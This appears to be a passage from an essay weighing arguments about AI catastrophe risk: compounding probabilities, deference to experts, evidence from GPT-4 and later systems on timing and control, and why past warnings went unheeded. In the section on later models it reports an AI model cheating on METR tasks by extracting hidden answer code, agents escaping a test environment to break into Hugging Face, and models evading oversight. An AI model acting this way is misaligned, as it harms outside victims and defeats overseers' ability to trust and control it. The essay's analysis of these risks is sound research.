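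An argument with many steps is weaker than it feels, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six together have only a 26% chance. Carlsmith, whose own argument has six premises, says that on some days the usual story of AI takeover seems suspiciously specific to him.

Multiplying probabilities can also make the risk look too low. Carlsmith's 2021 figures gave about an 8% chance that the five premises that followed the arrival of powerful AI would all hold, which is roughly what five steps at 60% each come to. Someone can think each step more likely than not and end up 92% sure of safety without noticing, a figure they might never have given if asked directly. A catastrophe may also happen by a route that the six premises don't describe. And a good outcome requires several steps too, since companies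 must notice dangerous behaviour, understand it, and be willing to give up money to fix it.

Suspecting that an argument has a hidden flaw is a different kind of doubt. Suppose an argument persuades someone that the risk is 50%, but he thinks there is a 30% chance that he has missed a serious mistake, and without the argument he would put the risk at 1%. Weighting the two estimates by their probabilities gives about 35%. His doubt considerably reduces the argument's effect on his estimate, but it would have to be very strong to justify ignoring the argument altogether.

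For some people it is that strong. In his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in January 2013, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his own theories. The book seemed obviously right to Alexander. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he couldn't believe he had been fooled. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and his mind kept changing for several more rounds.

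He escaped by reading other eccentric historians, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but couldn't all be right. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. If false arguments convince him as easily as true ones, his being convinced is not evidence that an argument is true.

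Alexander thinks most people are in this position on most subjects. He expects he could out-argue an average uneducated person, and that the person would be sensible to refuse to change their mind. Politicians and swindlers can do the same, and the persuasion experiments suggest that AI systems can do it even better. Refusing to believe anything that sounds weird is crude, but it protects people who have no better defence.

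He doesn't want everyone to adopt it. He writes that people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. A society may need a few people like Yudkowsky and many more who wait for others to check an argument before they accept it.

Deferring to experts is harder on AI than on ancient history, because Bengio and LeCun disagree about AI, whereas the professors agree that Velikovsky was wrong. Still, the field as a whole does not regard the danger as absurd, since the median researcher has given extinction at least a 5% chance. A layperson may reasonably adopt a figure like that even if she doesn't trust her own judgement of the arguments at all.

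The averaging rule also applies to people who refuse to listen to arguments. Suppose a man says he will worry only when he sees a dangerous machine. If he thinks there is a 20% chance he will see one, and seeing it would raise his estimate of the probability that advanced AI is dangerous to 50%, then his estimate should already be at least 10%.

### The case against trusting later fear

That sum assumes his later self will be right. Carlsmith raises the obvious objection with the example of someone afraid of flying. She knows that once she is on the plane, a crash will feel much more likely. She shouldn't raise her estimate of the risk today, because sitting in the seat will frighten her without giving her any new information about the plane.

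Philosophers have discussed the same problem as the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. On this principle, if you suppose that you will give a claim a certain probability in the future, you should give it that probability now. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman eating spaghetti for dinner is sure that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will give a low probability to having eaten spaghetti. She obviously shouldn't doubt it now, while she is eating it. The averaging rule therefore covers only changes of mind that a person expects to come from learning something, not from forgetting or panic.

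Carlsmith replies that it is a judgement call, but that on AI he tends to trust his future self, who will have far more data. He also thinks some things are hard to grasp from a distance. A soldier at the front, for example, knows better what a casualty is than a journalist who has the correct number of them. If he one day meets a very capable AI and finds it isn't so frightening, he thinks he should take that as evidence too, and not dismiss his calm as a bias.

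His answer about data is strong, but it supports trusting what he will know, not what he will feel. His answer about the soldier is weaker, because the soldier understands better than the journalist how bad a death is but may have no better idea of how likely the army is to lose. Similarly, fear of a powerful AI might help someone understand how bad a catastrophe would be without helping her estimate its probability.

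Carlsmith's experience with the simulated village also counts against him. An appealing picture changed how he felt about a question, though he had learnt almost nothing new about it. Someone whose feelings respond to pictures this way should expect a charming AI to make her too calm and a sinister one to make her too afraid. People also get used to things quickly. Carlsmith notes that an achievement that sounded terrifying in advance can seem ordinary when it happens, because the person seeing it still has the same old apartment and the same back pain.

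Fear is evidence of danger only if it varies with the danger. A nervous passenger is just as frightened on a safe plane as on a faulty one, so her fear is no evidence that the plane is faulty. An engineer's fear deserves more attention if she becomes frightened only when she hears an unusual noise from the engine.

Someone who expects the next AI model to alarm her can give that future alarm partial weight now. In Carlsmith's example, the person expects to be 50% confident that advanced AI is dangerous after meeting a scary-smart model, but her calmer guess is that 20% would be the right response. If she thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, she can use their average, 35%, for that case. If she also thinks there is an 80% chance that the model will be scary-smart, and would be at 10% if it weren't, her credence today is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%.

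## What the new systems were evidence for, and against

Someone who had read every published result on language models by the autumn of 2022, and who was neither charmed nor frightened by fluent machines, would have learnt little from ChatGPT about what machines could do. OpenAI built it from a model that had finished training early that year, and programmers could already pay to use similar ones. Such a reader would mainly have learnt that training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it much easier to talk to, and that millions of people wanted to talk to it.

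GPT-4 would have taught her more, because the published trends had left open what a better model would be able to do.

### What GPT-4 added to the trend

From 2020, researchers published "scaling laws", curves that show how a model's loss falls as engineers use more computing power and data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Anyone who knew the curves would have expected roughly this, although any trend can stop.

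The curves did not show which abilities a lower loss would bring. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while the model behind the first ChatGPT scored around the bottom tenth. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that GPT-4's ranking was too high, because the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. Even so, GPT-4 clearly passed an exam that the older model had clearly failed. Anyone who had expected language models never to get past fluent nonsense should have moved their estimated date for human-level AI much earlier.

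GPT-4 did not show that a machine could do long pieces of work. Exam questions are short, and its training text contains many like them. The testing organisation METR gives models many tasks that people have also done, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4's horizon as three and a half minutes. In 2023 nobody could tell from GPT-4 alone whether time horizons would take three years or thirty to grow from minutes to weeks.

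### The evidence on timing now

Time horizons have grown quickly so far. The same table gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three and a half hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a stricter version that requires 80% success, and traces a rise from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from four hours to a working month, or about 160 hours, in under two years.

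One reason for caution is that a computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. Models improve fastest at such tasks, because engineers can automatically reward every success in training. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, also covers work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to research next is probably more like these two tasks than like fixing a bug.

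Naam complains that time horizons are a poor guide to real work, where instructions are vague and tools break. Using data OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's chart gives time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it is less damaging to the chart than it sounds. If agents improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, they would reach any given level on it about 20 months later. Naam's more serious claim is that they are improving more slowly on real work, so the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a less gloomy picture of the same company. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would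 take a person two to four hours. The two findings are compatible because agents can do nearly half of the three-hour tasks and still fail one in five of the 16-minute ones. They are becoming more capable much faster than they are becoming reliable.

Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks and interview about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. thezvi quotes the report's conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thinks AI probably accounts for most of the increase, and it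 is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not account for most of it. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress within a year, but had changed its mind about the obstacles several times.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger than it is. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability when companies began training models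 to reason at length before answering, but not on the fourth.

Outsiders can't check the assessment properly either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a co-founder as saying that publishing the details would give other companies a road map for going faster. That is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress is good for a share price. Outsiders therefore largely have to take the assessment on trust. METR is more credible here than Anthropic because it takes no payment from the companies for such work.

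It still should not have changed a well-informed observer's views much. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's calculation with newer unreleased models gave 1.9. Many people sharply shortened their forecasts anyway. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. thezvi suspects that many of the others were belatedly accepting what the companies had been telling them for months.

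Other forecasts still put human-level AI decades away. In AI Impacts' latest survey, from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2042, but did not give the same odds for every occupation until 2098. Both standards are higher than human-level AI as this report uses the term, the answers predate the agents of 2026, and experts have underestimated AI before. But METR's results on judgement give the later date some support, since most occupations involve a lot of judgement.

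There is also a wide range of views in between. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, but rates its arrival within ten years as more likely than not. The timing premise doesn't depend on the fastest forecasts, either. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 could easily think that is soon enough to matter now, as people do with climate change.

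### Whether GPT-4 made the control premise less likely

Older writing about dangerous AI often features machines that take a wish too literally. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a machine asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building may throw her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what people mean and can explain why flooding the room is bad.

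Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thinks this should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute less worried. He distinguishes building a system that can read a description of an outcome and report how highly people would rate it from building an AI that pursues the highly rated outcomes. Barnett argues that the institute's writers expected both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4 nearly does the first. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as sensible as an ordinary person's.

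His point is that GPT-4 gives its verdicts openly. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or keep quiet, and then nobody could use its understanding. He doesn't claim that these writers thought an advanced AI would fail to understand people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

The usual reply is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about what people want, rather than to understand it. A con artist can understand very well what his victims want without caring whether they get it. Soares has written that most of the problem is getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen target at all, and that choosing the target is a much smaller part.

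The older texts give each side something to quote. Barnett can cite the examples of the burning building and the broom, in which the wish itself leaves things out, and a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. If that were true, machines would master English just before they became unstoppable, too late for their understanding to help. GPT-4 is strong evidence against that claim. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected such command of language so early.

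The best source for the reply is the institute's 2017 technical agenda. It says that a system's makers must build it to pursue their intentions, because being clever enough to work them out is not sufficient. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. The agenda cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the point, so nobody invented it after GPT-4 to rescue the theory. Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* gave the reply its slogan, but Barnett reads the essay differently. In his reading, the genie cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote down, but they wrote down the wrong one and so failed at the first job, specifying the goal.

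Barnett has the stronger historical argument, since these writers clearly expected trouble with both jobs. How much GPT-4 should reduce someone's worry depends on how hard they had thought the first job was. Suppose a reader in 2017 gave people a 50% chance of managing the first job and, if they did, a 40% chance of managing the second, which made the chance of a good outcome 20%. If GPT-4 raised the first figure to 90%, the chance of a good outcome rose to 36%. She should be noticeably less worried, but still very worried. A reader who had already given the first job a 95% chance should be almost as worried as before.

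A further objection is that a verdict as good as an ordinary person's may not be good enough. A powerful AI searching millions of plans for the one with the highest score will tend to find plans that the scorer has scored too highly, just as a clever accountant finds gaps in a tax code. Barnett answers that the early essays asked for no more than human judgement. That is a fair reading of the essays, but it doesn't make the scorer any safer to rely on.

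GPT-4's good behaviour is also weak evidence that it cares. OpenAI trained it to give answers that people liked, so it would probably have behaved well in conversation whether or not anything like caring lay behind the answers. Still, its obedience should have made people at least slightly less worried about control, because they would rightly have become more worried if it had regularly defied its users.

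Later models have made the gap between knowing what people want and caring about it easier to see. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected so much cheating that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But a model this capable presumably understood that its testers wanted it to solve the problem.

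### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, in what was supposed to be a sealed environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August, METR published an investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The incident looks like a small loss of control. No person chose the target or approved the plan, and the harm fell on Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

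The attack also looks like the work of agents pursuing an assigned task in a poorly contained test. OpenAI had asked them to hack, so their attack on a computer system can be explained without supposing that they wanted power or survival. On this reading, the main lesson is to contain tests of this kind better.

The control premise never required a machine with ambitions of its own, so the second reading doesn't refute it, though people who prefer that reading often treat it as a reason not to worry. Wiener's bottle factory bankrupted its owner while pursuing an assigned task. The two readings differ mostly in what they predict. If the cause was a hacking test with weak containment, agents doing ordinary office work should stay within their limits, and stronger containment should end the problem. If agents trained to score well tend to go after whatever produces the score, similar things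 should happen in tasks unrelated to hacking, and more capable agents should get past stronger containment.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is evidence for the more worrying prediction, because METR had set it ordinary software problems. Repeating the July test with a clear instruction to leave outside systems alone would be more informative. If the agents obeyed, the original break-in would look like the result of careless instructions. If they broke in anyway, and especially if they hid it or tried to prevent people from stopping them, their behavior would be much harder to explain as a mistake in the set-up.

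An ideal observer should have become more worried about control, though perhaps not by much. Laboratory tests had already found models evading oversight when researchers pushed them to reach a goal by any means. The break-in added a real victim, collaboration between agents, and proof that a leading company could fail to notice. But it was not the discovery that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had said would worry them. It also led to some repairs. OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, growing faster after the company responded to the incident.

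### When news about timing justifies more fear

The systems of 2023 were therefore strong evidence about timing but weak, mildly reassuring evidence about control. Yet many people who changed their minds that year reported a new fear of AI in general. That was the right response for someone who already accepted the control premise and had worried little because the danger seemed remote, such as the researcher whose estimate for the next 20 years rose ninefold.

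An earlier date can also make the control premise more likely. Suppose a woman is sure that human-level AI will come eventually. She thinks it would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe if it came before 2045, because people would have had little time to learn how to control it, and a 5% chance if it came later. Before GPT-4, she gives the early date a 20% chance, so her overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%. After seeing GPT-4, she raises the chance of the early date to 80%, and the same calculation gives 17%. Her estimate has roughly doubled, though she has learnt nothing new about how AI would behave if it came early or late.

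That reasoning depends on the extra years being useful. They would be if researchers spent them on safety, but much less so if nobody took the problem seriously until advanced AI was close. AI might also speed up safety research along with everything else, in which case fewer years would not mean proportionally less work.

A model may also speed up AI research without posing a high risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research, but still agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

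The change is not justified in someone who had never thought about control, found GPT-4 uncannily clever, and concluded that it or its successors would turn on people. Cleverness alone doesn't support that conclusion, and GPT-4's conduct was slight evidence against it. Anyone who changed her mind can check whether she made this mistake by asking how dangerous she would have thought human-level AI in 2021 if told it was 15 years away. If she would have thought it very dangerous, GPT-4 gave her good reason to be afraid. If not, she needs to be able to name what she has learnt about control since then, and if she changed her mind in the spring of 2023, it will almost certainly be something she read.

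## Why the early warnings moved so few people, and what that shows

Most of what a newly worried person could read about control in the spring of 2023 had been in print for years. Wiener's article about machines that pursue the wrong purpose was almost 63 years old, and it had drawn attention. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper story about Wiener with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Four months after Wiener's article appeared, *Science* printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program Wiener had used as his example.

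### What the critics replied

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes the central passage of Samuel's refutation of Wiener. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He held that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody has put in, which is the claim Wiener had set out to rebut. He said any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer".

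Samuel's best point was that people can explain what a program does without supposing that it wants anything. He knew every rule by which his program adjusted its weights. That was a good answer to anyone who feared that a 1960 computer might develop its own ambitions.

Samuel's reply was a poor answer to Wiener, whose example was a bottle factory that ruins its owner by following instructions. A programmer who sets a goal and lets the machine derive the steps has not chosen those steps, and Wiener expected the trouble to come from just these "subsidiary intentions". Samuel was well placed to see this, since his own program had learnt to beat him. But he was right about the practical danger. The program played a board game and he could switch it off, so a reader who agreed with him and did nothing about AI lost nothing for decades.

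Near the end of his career, Samuel returned to the subject in comments on an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worry "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". Yet he also faulted Wiener for having thought in 1952 that computers would always be severely limited, when chips with a million circuit elements were now on the way. In another draft of these comments, he feared that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession. The two drafts can be reconciled, because the great deal of good computers had done by 1981 did not test a warning about much more capable machines.

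John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, reviewed Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. His best argument was that Weizenbaum's standard was too vague. Weizenbaum called some projects "obscene", such as connecting computers to animal brains, but gave no rule for recognising others, and McCarthy thought officials could use the word against any research they disliked. He also compared the objection to computer psychiatry with old religious objections to dissecting corpses. The Church eventually decided that doctors could treat the body as a machine without denying that it housed a soul.

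The complaint about vagueness was fair, because even a laboratory director persuaded by the book would not have known what to stop. The comparison with dissection is weaker, because a corpse can't be misled, while Weizenbaum had watched people confide in a program that understood nothing. McCarthy added that a struggle over academic jobs at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called this absurd, and even if it had been true, it would not have made the book wrong.

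Not everyone on McCarthy's side was so dismissive. Ben Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote to thank him for the review and enclosed his own notes. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"* (1976), Kuipers says the book seems to contain important concerns, but that "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers obscure them. Weizenbaum's tone evidently kept the people who could have acted on his concerns from listening to him.

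Brown and Duguid (2001), who criticized Joy in *Don't Count Society Out*, agreed that the new technologies posed a profound challenge, but complained that prophets of technology overlook how society slows and redirects inventions. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recall the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. The example is a good reason to distrust both kinds of forecast, but it doesn't show that the bombs were safe.

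### Too far off, too vague, too expensive

These replies can't explain why most people did nothing, because few people read them. Perhaps most did nothing because the danger was a long way off. In 1960 nobody knew how a machine more capable than people would work, so a talented mathematician who spent ten years trying to make one safe would probably have wasted that time. Bengio also carried on in 2019 because the danger seemed distant.

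But some people in the field expected the machines soon. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. There is little sign that people who believed forecasts like his were very interested in Wiener's warnings, which suggests that distance alone did not keep people calm.

If a danger is decades away, that justifies doing little about it now, but not nothing. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) borrows an example from Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who says it is too early to act should be able to produce a timetable of what to do and when, and he suspects that people without one are procrastinating. His demand for a timetable is reasonable,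 even though the example assumes that the aliens are certainly coming, which is more than anyone knew about human-level AI in 2017.

The warnings were also hard to act on, because readers couldn't tell when the danger would arrive or test whether it was real. Wiener gave no date, Good gave one that turned out to be wrong, and neither described an observation that would settle whether people could keep control.

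The sceptics were not much more precise. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers who mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other said programs would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy.

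Programs were then scoring 50% to 60% on these questions. Within months one had reached about 70%, and by the middle of 2019 programs had passed 90%, so the prediction probably held for the two years it covered and not much longer. Yudkowsky concludes that people who can't say what is impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about ten. That goes a little too far, since someone who has no idea whether it will rain on Thursday may still know that it won't snow in July. But she knows this from a record of many past Julys, and nobody has a record like that for human-level AI.

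Another possibility is that AI researchers resisted the warnings because accepting them meant doubting the value of their own work. If so, people with less to lose should have been persuaded sooner, and for the most part they were. Joy made computers, Tallinn had made his money from Skype, and Price was a philosopher. Yudkowsky is an exception, since he had to condemn his own project. But the same pattern would appear if AI researchers were calmer because they knew how weak their programs were. Nor can this explain why the general public took no interest, since most people had no career in AI to protect.

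### Smoke in a waiting room

People may also have been waiting for one another to react. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let what looked like smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75% of the students who sat alone, but by 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it.

Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real students. In five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, although it became thick enough to make them cough. If each student had a 75% chance of reporting it and they didn't affect one another, someone would report it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

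Yudkowsky thinks each student was afraid of looking frightened, so each kept a calm face while glancing at the others and saw only calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it still gets people out of a building. On his account, it works because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

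Yudkowsky argues that no achievement in AI will ever do the same, because people can always explain it away. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learnt that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, impressed him more because its methods were more general. But he admitted that neither he nor anyone else knew whether it meant human-level AI was ten years away.

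In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts strongly agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of how fire alarms work or with the importance he gives to the lack of one for AI. Grace accepts that people are ashamed to look afraid, and that this makes them too slow to act. But real alarms don't reliably overcome a group's influence. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until somebody in a vest told them to go.

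Grace thinks fire alarms work by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving a nervous person a reason to leave besides her own nerves. In a school or university, someone in authority will also be angry with anyone who stays. Most of these effects come in degrees, so she doubts that people need a single moment when everyone becomes free to act. One person can say she smells something, another can agree, and a third can get up to look. She thinks worry about most dangers has grown this way, usually too slowly.

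Research outside the laboratory gives her some support. Latané and Darley wanted to explain cases like the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which newspapers said many neighbours had watched without helping. The podcast Skeptoid points out that only a few people saw or heard anything, and that three tried to help. It also cites a study of video recordings in which bystanders usually stepped in during public conflicts. But AI is more like smoke from a vent, which is more ambiguous than a street fight.

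Events since 2022 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky predicted that people would always fear looking stupid if they called human-level AI imminent. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio said it might be five years away, and hundreds of experts signed a statement about extinction. The heads of AI companies were soon saying similar things. No single event made such claims respectable. But Yudkowsky did foresee that many impressive results might lead some sober sceptics to say human-level AI was fifteen years away, and that others would still disagree, as LeCun does.

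If embarrassment kept researchers from voicing their worry before that, an anonymous survey should find more worry than their public statements suggested. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher gave an outcome as bad as extinction a 5% chance, and about half wanted more priority for safety research. Only a year earlier, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known people in the field, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. So there probably was some hidden concern. This test is incomplete, though, because researchers who see calm colleagues may sincerely conclude that all is well and have no hidden worry to report.

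Nobody ran such a survey in Wiener's or Weizenbaum's day. In those decades, most of the neglect came from the danger seeming distant and the warnings being vague. Embarrassment and what people stood to lose by heeding the warnings mattered more after about 2014, when the machines were improving and researchers had heard the argument.

### Why neglect proves nothing

The neglect of a warning doesn't show that it was right, though its defenders sometimes count the neglect in its favour. They mention Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna who found in the 1840s that handwashing prevented deaths after childbirth, and whose colleagues largely rejected his findings. But people remember Semmelweis because he was right, and they forget the doctors who were ignored and wrong.

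Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 warnings of disaster are true, and that people ignore 80% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. They then ignore 40 true warnings and 855 false ones, so about 4.5% of the ignored warnings are true, compared with 5% of all warnings. With these invented figures, being ignored counts very slightly against a warning. It could count in a warning's favour only if people ignored a larger share of true warnings than of false ones, in which case they would do better to reverse their judgements.

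The fact that people ignored a warning isn't much evidence against it either, particularly when they never looked for a mistake in it. Bengio was calm in 2019 because he thought the machines were far away, so his calm wasn't evidence that Russell was wrong about control.

### Fission, ozone and alarms that proved false

Szilard and Fermi disagreed only briefly about nuclear fission. By Szilard's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote. Fermi answered "ten per cent". Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

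Yudkowsky uses Fermi to show how badly experts judge timing. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he produced one. The example is a bit unfair to Fermi, because things given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, and he was also quick to test the idea.

The test was clear because the argument depended on how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when a neutron splits it. If two of them each split another atom, the number of splits doubles at every step, and after 80 doublings it exceeds 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If fewer than one does so on average, the process dies out. In March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn measured the number at Columbia University and found about two neutrons per split atom. Other teams, including Fermi's, got similar results.

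Even so, governments were slow to act. Szilard helped write the letter that Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt, and its first result was a committee with $6,000 to spend. When the United States took the warning seriously, it built the bomb because it feared Germany would build one first. People who heed a warning about a technology may therefore speed up its development. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and by the end of 2015 they had helped found OpenAI.

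The ozone layer is a better example of a warning that led to protection. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone.

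Grace identifies a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences as the closest thing to a fire alarm about CFCs. The report, prompted by people who were already worried, found strong support for the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs from most spray cans but still allowed them in refrigerators, where they were much harder to replace. The scientific argument applied equally to both uses, and the government acted first on the one that was easier to give up. AI doesn't provide such a clean test of whether the difficulty of acting on a warning explains why people don't act.

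Then the argument seemed to weaken. As chemists improved their models, the Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. The next year Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the low readings too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

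No model had predicted the ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs. About two weeks later, scientists who had flown into the hole announced firm evidence that chlorine caused it. When they made the agreement, the negotiators had a thirteen-year-old theory and a frightening observation that nobody had fully explained. Although its forecasts were wrong, the theory mattered because without it nobody would have known what to ban.

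Many alarms have proved false. Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, which did not happen. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came. Around 450 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

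*Effects and Outcomes of the Global Warming Alarm* (2011), by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, lists 26 past alarms about harm caused by people. Green and Armstrong judged the alarms false or overblown and the responses mostly harmful, and they expected the same of the alarm about climate change. Their list is easy to criticise because it includes lead in petrol, asbestos, second-hand smoke and CFCs, all of which turned out to be dangerous. They were also trying to discredit the climate alarm, which put them in a bad position to choose comparisons.

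Some cases in the collection were false alarms, so it is a reason to start out fairly doubtful of any new prediction of disaster. It is less relevant to the warnings from Wiener and Good, which moved few people, because governments had acted on most of the 26 alarms in the collection.

The warnings about fission and ozone described a mechanism that scientists could check piece by piece before the disaster, and Wiener's did not. Ehrlich also described a mechanism and gave a date, but events refuted him within about ten years. The timing premise can now be checked in a somewhat similar way, because researchers can compare time horizons and old forecasts with results. The control premise can be checked only partly. Researchers can test whether today's models cheat or evade oversight, but they can't yet test what an AI more capable than people would do.

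### Acting now or waiting for a sign

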